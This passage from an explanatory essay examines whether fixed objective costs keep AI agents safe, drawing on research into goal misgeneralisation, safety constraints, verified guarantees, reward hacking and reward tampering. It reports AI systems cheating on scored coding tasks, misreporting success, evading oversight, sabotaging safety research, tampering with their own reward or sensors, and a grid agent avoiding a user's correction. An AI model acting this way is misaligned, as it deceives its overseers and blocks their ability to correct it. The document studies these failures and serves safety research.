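Later work confirmed the CoinRun result. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be anywhere, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may have come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, since the trained agent did not seek out the coin and ran past it.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.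 Designers can't easily tell in advance how much variety a task needs.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare cases matter. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops when the mouse's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in fewer than 1% of mazes, a mouse that ignores cheese and runs to the corner loses less than 0.01 on average, so training can accept it. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets later, and each mistake lowers its score by 0.8, its average falls 0.72 short of the best possible. The paper's theorem shows that training permits such a policy, but not how often training will find it.

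Their remedy is to train on the situations where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ in situation $\theta$, the training seeks

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

A mouse that ignores cheese would meet more and more mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the ideal solution is also within 0.01 of the best average score on any mix of situations from the training space. Current methods only approximate the ideal solution. They did better than standard training in simple mazes but still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

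A fixed cost could be useful here, because the method needs a reward that is correct in rare situations, and a well-written guardrail would supply one. The method also needs a way to create those situations. A simulator can include people on crutches if its designers think of them, but the theorem doesn't cover anything outside the simulator.

A related problem is that agents that plan through intermediate targets may favour targets they cannot reach. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an evaluator that rejects such targets also reduces goal misgeneralisation. A similar evaluator could probably check the targets that LeCun's upper planner sets for the lower one, but it would be another trained module.

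### Limits on the average

Designers could replace the weighted guardrail with a constraint. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one quantity while keeping another below a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi)\le b$$

Here $J^R$ and $J^C$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and safety cost, and $b$ is the limit on $J^C$. Because $J^C$ is an average, a robot with a limit of 0.1 per trip could cause an accident with a cost of 100 once in every 1,000 trips and still meet the limit.

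A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrangian penalty, which is a weight $\lambda$ that rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J^R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J^C(\pi)-b\big)$$

Suppose the hospital allows an average of 0.1 close passes per encounter, and $\lambda$ replaces the proximity weight. $\lambda$ starts at zero, so the robot squeezes past. Each close pass raises $\lambda$ by 0.9, and each encounter without one lowers it by 0.1. After nine close passes $\lambda$ is 8.1 and the robot waits. Two encounters later $\lambda$ is 7.9, and the robot squeezes past again. From then on the robot squeezes past one person in every ten, which is the limit.

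This is safer than a configurator that can choose any weight, because more harm raises the weight. But the robot has to do some harm before the weight rises, and the average does not protect the tenth person in the corridor.

Safety costs cannot be negative, so if $b$ is zero, keeping the average cost within the limit means that no harm ever happens. In practice, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) note in *SafeDreamer* that existing Lagrangian methods often break limits close to zero, or keep within them but fail at the task. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), safe reinforcement learning can help an agent reach temporary goals, but it does not in general guarantee conditions that must hold at all times, whatever the environment does.

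### Limits at every step

A control barrier function applies to each step instead of the average. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger, and permit only actions that satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

For the hospital robot, $h$ could be the distance to the nearest person minus 1 metre. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the robot may use at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step. It can approach by 0.4 metres from 3 metres away, and by 0.1 metres from 1.5 metres away. If the person stands still, the robot never comes within a metre.

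If a person 3 metres away walks a metre closer in one step, however, the robot has to back off by 0.6 metres, which it cannot do with a wall behind it. The guarantee therefore requires engineers to choose $h$ so that the robot always has a permitted action. Here, they would have to treat the dead end as dangerous before the robot enters it.

A barrier filter can check every action just before it reaches the motors, whether the action came from a plan or a habit. It has no weight for the configurator to lower, and it does not rely on the critic. This would close all three gaps in LeCun's design, as long as the filter measures the situation correctly and predicts the next step well enough.

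Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, note that classical filters typically need a known description of the state, known dynamics and a hand-designed set of safe states. *SafeDojo* (2026) likewise says that control-theoretic methods can prevent violations in advance but depend on a hand-written safety signal. That requirement is consistent with LeCun's proposal, since he wants designers to write the guardrails. But barrier functions suit distances and speeds much better than empathy. For harms that nobody can measure directly, designers must still rely on learned filters like the one for the bag of Skittles.

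### Constraints inside a world model

*SafeDreamer*, which cites LeCun's design, comes closer to it. In one version, the planner uses a learned world model to simulate many action sequences and estimate the reward and safety cost of each. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, the planner chooses among those by reward. Otherwise it looks for the lowest cost. A large reward therefore cannot make the planner accept a large violation, at least when the estimates are right and there are enough safe sequences to choose from.

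Huang and colleagues tested several versions on five simulated tasks in which robots used only camera images to move around without hitting things. One version earned about as much reward as earlier methods such as LAMBDA, and its safety cost was 94.3% lower.

That version does not plan when it acts. It follows a reactive policy trained on imagined sequences with a Lagrangian penalty. So a reactive policy can stay close to a strict limit on the kind of task it was trained on. The agents trained separately for each task, so the result is not evidence of how they would behave in unfamiliar conditions, which is where the CoinRun agent failed.

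The planning versions also used a learned cost rather than a fixed one. The simulator defined the true safety cost, but the agent learned to predict it, and the planner scored imagined states with those predictions. Huang and colleagues also distrusted the critic's long-range estimates of safety cost, so they tested plans against the limit by extending the average cost over the planning horizon to the whole episode. A predicted cost of 0.3 over 15 steps would become 20 over 1,000 steps. But a rival planner with no cost critic struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, even with a perfect simulator, because its planning horizon was too short.

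Nath and colleagues accounted for the world model's errors. They trained a JEPA world model on camera images, along with a classifier for forbidden states. They measured the model's errors on data kept out of training and used them to draw a margin around each predicted path. Their planner accepts a plan only if the whole margin stays clear of the forbidden states and the plan stays close to familiar data.

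They tested the planner in simulation, with about 35 trials for each task. One task limited the angle of a joint, another kept a robot's gripper below 9 cm while it moved a cube, and the third had two arms carry a rope around an obstacle. These are the shares of trials without a violation:

| Planner | Joint angle | Gripper height | Rope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Learned safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
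| Constraint without a margin | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Constraint with a margin | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The third row shows that a hard constraint was not enough. That planner was supposed to reject any path that it predicted would break the rule. The gripper still went too high in the simulated world in more than two-thirds of trials, even though the constraint held in the model's predictions.

The margin fixed most of this with a modest drop in success. With it, the two arms got the rope to its goal in 89% of trials, compared with 100% for the planner without constraints. The planner needed about 0.65 seconds per step for the rope, which would be slow for a robot near a moving person.

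Nath and colleagues also prove that the chance of the true path leaving the margin is no higher than a limit the user sets. For a limit of 10% over 20 steps, the method allows a 0.5% chance at each step and needs at least 199 held-out examples to set a finite margin. A limit of one in a million over the same 20 steps would need about 20 million examples.

The proof assumes that errors during use resemble those in the held-out data. Nath and colleagues collected that data from random movements with varied starting points and goals. A planner instead tends to favour plans that look good because the model is wrong, so its errors may be larger. The margin also applies to the model's representation, so the classifier still has to recognise a forbidden state correctly.

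### What a proof would cover

Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for much more capable systems. In their "guaranteed safe AI" framework, a verifier checks that the system meets its safety specification in the world model and produces an auditable proof or an auditable bound on the chance of failure.

They argue that testing alone is not enough, because testers can miss failures that users soon find. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

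The hospital robot's specification might require it to be stationary whenever anyone is within half a metre. Suppose that, in the world model, people move at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop. While braking, the robot covers 0.25 metres and a person covers at most 1 metre, so the robot must start braking when someone is 1.75 metres away. A verifier could prove that a small braking program always does this, and the proof would hold whatever action the planner, critic or reactive policy proposed.

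The main objection to the framework is that a proof is only as good as its world model and specification. A visitor running at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres while the robot brakes, so the two collide. The proof is still valid, but its world model did not include runners. The proof also would not help a patient frightened by a robot parked at exactly the permitted distance, because the specification does not cover fear.

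Designers can respond with a more cautious model, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for one that overestimates possible effects where feasible. If the model allows for people moving at 6 metres per second, the robot must brake at 3.75 metres. That covers the runner, but the robot might hardly move in a busy hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to include every possible future effect relevant to the specification. Engineers might manage this for a braking program, but for an agent that can use the internet, they would need to anticipate an enormous range of effects.

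Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on such proofs, accepts much of the objection. In *Safeguarded AI*, she expects that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She also proposes monitors that check whether new observations fit the world model. In the hospital, if a monitor detected in time that somebody was moving faster than the model allowed, it might hand control to a more cautious backup program.

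### Progress to 2026

Ammann's programme belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has backed it with £59 million. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely and had made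 society's resilience to AI the new focus.

The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continues. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page instead lists eight new cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent, but the field also suits the method. Engineers can describe exactly what a program's instructions do, so the world model is much less of a problem than in a hospital corridor.

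Ammann also cites a good precedent, an earlier US defence programme in which verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. In its call for the new projects, ARIA (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification.

One aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents. A proof that a sandbox has no unintended exits would hold for any agent inside it, whatever cost the agent minimised. The proof would not cover the accounts, machines and money that people let the agent use.

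## Does stronger optimisation widen the gap between the cost and its purpose?

Suppose a fixed cost does decide everything the agent does. Its owners will still want it to get better at its job, and a better planner finds plans with a lower cost. If the designers left something out of the cost, some of those plans will score well because of the omission. Researchers have given learning agents fixed objectives for decades, so we have a long record of what happens as agents improve.

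### Green blocks and lane centres

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, but the agent also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle the same few blocks instead of racing (DeepMind, 2020).

The blocks were a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for steps that usually lead towards the goal. Shaping is harmless if leaving a place takes away whatever reward the agent gained by arriving, because driving in a circle then earns no net reward. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward works this way, but the boat kept its points when it turned round.

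One badly scored game is weak evidence about the work of careful designers. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in 19 papers on self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and found flaws in almost all of them. At least 13 of the papers used shaping rewards, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or passing other vehicles.

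Another check is to work out how much risk a reward function would lead an agent to accept. Suppose a car earns 10,000 points for a completed trip, loses 10,000 for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. It will set off whenever the chance of a crash is below 50%, even though the penalty sounds severe.

Knox and colleagues note that their checks apply equally to cost functions. They studied the reward functions researchers wrote rather than accidents, and a flawed reward may do little harm with a weak agent in a simulator. But specialists had thought these functions good enough to publish, which is discouraging for anyone who has to get an intrinsic cost right before freezing it.

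### When can a proxy do no harm?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent could optimise a proxy without any risk of making things worse. A policy here is any rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

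An agent that switched from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would improve its score and make the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans a whole room or leaves it alone, because switching from one set of rooms to another can't raise the proxy while lowering the number of clean rooms.

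Now suppose the robot learns to clean part of a room:

| What the robot cleans | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The attic | 1 | 1 |
| The kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| The kitchen and 90% of the attic | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy ranks the first plan above the third, although the owner would much prefer the third. The reward is unchanged, and the robot's finer control alone has made the proxy hackable. A robot that cleans the kitchen and then has a 90% chance of cleaning the attic would produce the same averages.

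Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. Restricting the choice to policies that come close to the best proxy score, or to policies that rarely act at random, does not avoid the problem. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

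The result is different for a finite list of policies, where some imperfect proxy is unhackable as long as the list meets a condition that only rather odd lists violate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which proves a similar theorem about errors in world models, found that the original claim needs this condition. A planner that compares 800 definite action sequences has a finite list, so the result could apply to LeCun's design, but it shows only that an unhackable proxy exists. To find it, designers would need to know how the true reward ranks the plans, and every improvement to the planner makes the list longer.

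A hackable proxy may never cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that no agent is likely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also treats the definition as too restrictive and proposes another. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for nearly all imperfect proxies but does not show how much harm to expect from them.

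The work of Skalse and colleagues most undermines the idea that a narrow task can have a narrow reward. If the true reward includes everything people care about, a reward for clean rooms is a hackable proxy for it. They suggest several alternatives to pure reward maximisation, including learning under constraints. This is close to how LeCun publicly describes guardrails. The constraints would have to cover whatever the task reward leaves out.

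### Sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated tasks in traffic control, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game, and trained agents of different strengths on them. Five of the nine led to a drop in the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop came suddenly as the agents grew more capable.

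In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true aim was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 28 and the average speed of all 21, which is the proxy, rises to 26.7. Over 10 km, every journey takes 400 seconds if the car merges. If it waits for an hour first, the average journey takes about 530 seconds.

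Anyone who tested only the smaller networks would have thought average speed was a good proxy. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from visible trends will miss such changes. They also varied other abilities of the agents. Finer control over acceleration left the traffic proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. In the video game, longer training on one proxy helped at first and then did harm.

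Greater ability sometimes helped. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving longer and shooting less, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points, though some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The figure of five out of nine does not estimate how often proxies fail in general, because the researchers built all nine to be flawed.

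### A score that rises and then falls

The most careful measurements come from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its output as the objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the true quality of answers changes as the search for a high score intensifies. Collecting enough human opinions would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its output the gold score. They trained other reward models to imitate it and used those as proxy objectives.

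The simplest search in the study was best-of-$n$, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The average gold score of the chosen answers followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly it goes wrong. Taking $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ as an illustration gives this curve:

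| Answers compared, roughly | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

On this curve, comparing 22,000 answers gives no better result than comparing six. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The last row is far outside the range they tested.

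One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest. Among 100, it scored a tornado highest, at nearly four times the sponge's score, although the gold model scored the tornado below an average answer. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average across questions.

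Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, and a search that relies on this pattern can choose answers that are far too long. Ordinary noise in the proxy would not produce the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent random error, with both normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true score, so more search would be wasteful but not harmful.

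Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, but their result qualifies Pan's, because a more capable model may be safe enough if nobody optimises its answers too strongly against the proxy.

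*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, also fitted these methods well. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

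Designers could stop at the peak if they knew where it was. Gao and colleagues could find it because they had the gold score, but a real guardrail has no such score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the peak in advance for a general-purpose AI system, so developers should limit how far they optimise such systems. The argument is conceptual and seems too pessimistic for a narrow machine whose results people can check as they go. It is more persuasive for an agent whose plans people struggle to evaluate.

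The reinforcement-learning formula also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of revising the objective. If developers divide the training into $k$ rounds and train a fresh proxy for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. With the illustrative values above and $d = 10$, five rounds would raise it from 4.2 to 8.3. Developers lose this benefit if the cost must stay fixed for the agent's lifetime.

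### Agents that know they are cheating

Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a race, language models understand what people want from them, but they can still exploit flaws in how they are scored. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes an example from OpenAI's model o3. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already calculated and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no ten times out of ten.

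How often o3 cheated depended on the task. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, where o3 cheated in every run of one task. o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second set, which probably made the function easier to exploit, but those tasks may also have been harder.

Instructions made little difference to how often o3 planned to cheat. METR tried several prompts on one task, running each 20 times (results reprinted in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use methods the designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, the differences may be due to chance, but none of the prompts came close to stopping it.

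Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also covers a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, which found that a model that had learned to cheat in training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that it was not learning to disobey. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and it has known gaps.

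In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR normally estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. The estimate for this model was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

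The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found severe cases of an agent overstating its success or evading oversight in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined. He also reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been given, which would make the break-in a case of reward hacking.

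### Do stronger models cheat less?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Nearly every model passed almost all of the visible tests, but models with lower scores on a general-knowledge exam failed more of the hidden ones.

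Zhao and colleagues use the gap between the two pass rates as their measure of reward hacking. Some of the hacking was blatant, as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But some of the gap is probably honest failure, because a weak model may write a database that handles each command correctly but breaks when a user combines them. In both cases, a manager who saw only the visible tests would think the program worked better than it did.

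Even the strongest models had a gap, and it was larger on larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found large differences in how often they took illegitimate shortcuts, which ability alone does not seem to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model as R1-Zero, did so in only 0.6%. The main difference in their training, though not the only one, is that R1-Zero's developers relied on reinforcement learning. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model that scored 0% could still have a true rate of a few per cent. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

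That last result may explain why results differ across other studies. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. A benchmark of impossible tasks gave the same result, except for Anthropic's Claude models. A stronger model can do more tasks honestly, so it needs fewer shortcuts, but it can also find shortcuts that a weaker model would miss. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how hard the task is for the model and how its developers trained it.

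*BAITBENCH* (2026) fits this explanation. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took them more than half the time overall. They did so less often with larger datasets, which made an honest solution easier to find. Asking agents for valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. People usually give better models harder jobs, so greater honesty on today's jobs may not last.

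Short tests can also make a model look more honest than it is. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games that contained a planted way to cheat. They often needed several games to discover it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

Making the tests harder to exploit reduces cheating much more than asking models not to cheat. Thaman's changes to the test environment cut cheating by 88%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without reducing the success rate. In one task, o3 had copied the answers from a file that the designers had left accessible, but it did the work once Thaman removed access to the file. This supports LeCun's view that better engineering prevents many problems. However, Rogero notes that agents sometimes look for a workaround when developers block a shortcut, and engineers have to anticipate that too.

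### From trained scores to planned costs

Most of these agents learned from a score during training but did not calculate it when they acted. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its results in the evaluation. It had presumably learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded in training. LeCun's agent would instead calculate the cost of each plan before acting on it, which changes the problem in several ways.

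A correction would take effect faster. If designers add a cost term that penalises reading an answer file, a planner that recognises the file will avoid it in its next plan. Instructions had no such effect on o3. Engineers could also inspect each term of a proposed plan's cost before the agent carried out the plan. A planner could pick up a general habit of cheating, as Anthropic's model did, only through its critic and reactive policy, which still learn.

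On the other hand, planning is a search for low scores, and search can cause over-optimisation without any training. In the best-of-$n$ tests by Gao and colleagues, the language model stayed the same and only the number of candidates grew. A planner that compares many plans and carries out the lowest-scoring one is doing much the same thing, and it may optimise further, because it can refine its best candidates instead of drawing new ones at random.

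In SpecBench, a second comparison, an outer program repeatedly asked the coding agent for new versions of its software and chose which to develop further, in some set-ups by their visible test scores. The gap persisted through the extra rounds and widened in several set-ups, although Zhao and colleagues had expected that more rounds might turn brittle early versions into sound ones. The agent Codex had its largest gap when the program always kept the version with the best visible score.

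A defender of LeCun could object that these proxies were unusually easy to fool. A learned reward model has strange blind spots, and a set of tests covers only a sample of cases. A short formula applied to a laser scanner's reading has no blind spots of that kind. This is a fair argument for simple guardrails, but Pan's average-speed proxy was also a short formula. The agents could exploit it even though it measured speed correctly, because it left out the people on the slip road.

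The hospital robot could fail in the same way in its narrow corridor. Suppose a better world model lets it predict that people will back into a doorway if a heavy machine drives straight at them:

| Plan | Delay cost | Proximity cost | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Squeeze past | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Drive at the person until they back away | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The third plan has by far the lowest cost, and a hard constraint on proximity would also allow it, because the person moves away before the robot gets too close. The earlier robot waited only because its world model did not include its ability to frighten people.

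After the first complaint, the designers would probably add a term for speed. They could also limit the search with a quantiliser, a method Skalse and colleagues mention, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the best 1% can be. A planner that always chose the lowest-cost plan might choose the disaster every time. But a quantiliser will usually miss the best harmless plan, so a hospital that wants faster deliveries has a reason to narrow the fraction. Narrowing it to the best 0.01% raises the maximum share of disastrous plans to one in 100.

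## Would the agent change its cost, or what the cost is shown?

A planner that searches widely may also find plans that interfere with the cost itself. LeCun describes the intrinsic cost as immutable, meaning that training adjusts other parameters in the agent's networks but skips the ones that make up the intrinsic cost. Anything else that can write to the same memory could still change them.

The hospital robot works in the same building as its own computer, so with enough skill it might replace a chip or overwrite a file. It might also get a machine without the guardrail to do the work, or hang a towel over its own laser scanner. Ordinary actions can sometimes reach code that looks sealed off. For example, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) mention in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a player can run arbitrary code in some versions of Super Mario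 by making certain moves in the game.

### Two ways to tamper

Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the reward function from corrupting the information it receives. An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer could change its reward function by writing its own update that always gives the maximum reward. A self-driving car would corrupt the information if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and stopped driving. People call both wireheading, after the experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains. Ordinary reward hacking is different because the agent leaves its cost and sensors working as designed, as the robot does when it drives at people until they back away.

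Suppose the robot meets somebody in the narrow corridor, where waiting has a delay cost of 12. It could instead spend 2 units of delay replacing its cost function with one that always returns zero, and then squeeze past. Or it could spend 1 unit covering its scanner, and then squeeze past while the scanner reports an empty corridor. Squeezing past still has a delay cost of 4 and a proximity cost of 10 under the original function. The best plan depends on how the planner calculates the total:

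| Plan | Future function, future readings | Present function, future readings | Present function, predicted world |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Replace the function, squeeze past | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Cover the scanner, squeeze past | 5 | 5 | 15 |

In the first column, the planner predicts the number its cost module will later output. The replacement function always outputs zero, so only the 2 units for installing it count, and the robot replaces the function. In the second column, the planner applies its current function to the readings it expects. Replacing the function no longer lowers the predicted cost, but covering the scanner does. In the third column, the planner applies its current function to where people will actually be, and the robot waits.

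In symbols, the first kind of agent, at time $k$, minimises the left-hand sum and the other two minimise the right-hand one:

$$\sum_{t>k} C_t(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t>k} C_k(s_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost function installed at time $t$, and $s_t$ is its input. Everitt and colleagues call the second method current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

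LeCun's planner appears to work this way, since it applies its existing cost module to imagined states. Such an agent has no reason to rewrite the module just to get a lower number. This is a strength of his design, but it comes from how the agent plans, so it would hold even if the module were easy to overwrite.

It is less clear whether his agent belongs in the second column or the third. The world model is supposed to estimate the state of the world, including what the sensors miss, which suggests the third. But a JEPA model learns by predicting representations of future sensor data. If those representations describe what the scanner will report instead of where people are, covering the scanner lowers the cost. The arm in *V-JEPA 2* acts to match a goal picture, so a more capable version might lower its cost by holding a photograph of the finished task in front of its camera.

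### An agent that guards its cost

Using the present cost function creates a different problem when designers want to change it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter it by standing on certain squares.

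An agent that maximises its future reward changes its reward function so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a new one would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. A third agent also uses its current reward function but plans as if that function would guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or alter the function, so it accepts the user's correction and gathers diamonds.

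The third agent would suit LeCun's plan to improve guardrails by trial and error. But it has no reason to protect its guardrails from accidents or intruders, so the designers have to do that. Everitt and colleagues see this as a choice between an agent that defends its function and one that lets people change it.

Their results also require the function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose several delivery robots share a lift and can read each other's cost functions. A robot might then do better by its current cost function if it replaced that function with one that made it look cooperative, because the other robots would treat it better.

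Even an agent that guards its cost preserves only the cost as written. The robot might send a second robot without a guardrail, much as the refrigerator agent could write a second program. The second robot's close passes would add nothing to the first robot's cost. A hard constraint that blocks only commands to the first robot's own motors would not prevent those passes either.

Everitt and colleagues' other remedies for changes to the reward function do not keep the cost fixed. In one, the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about the reward they intend, much as in the off-switch game. In another, the agent works out which function people would have installed if it had followed a harmless default policy, and optimises that function. Neither agent gains by steering people towards an easier goal. Both may still seek more information than people want to give, and Everitt and colleagues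 mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

### The delusion box

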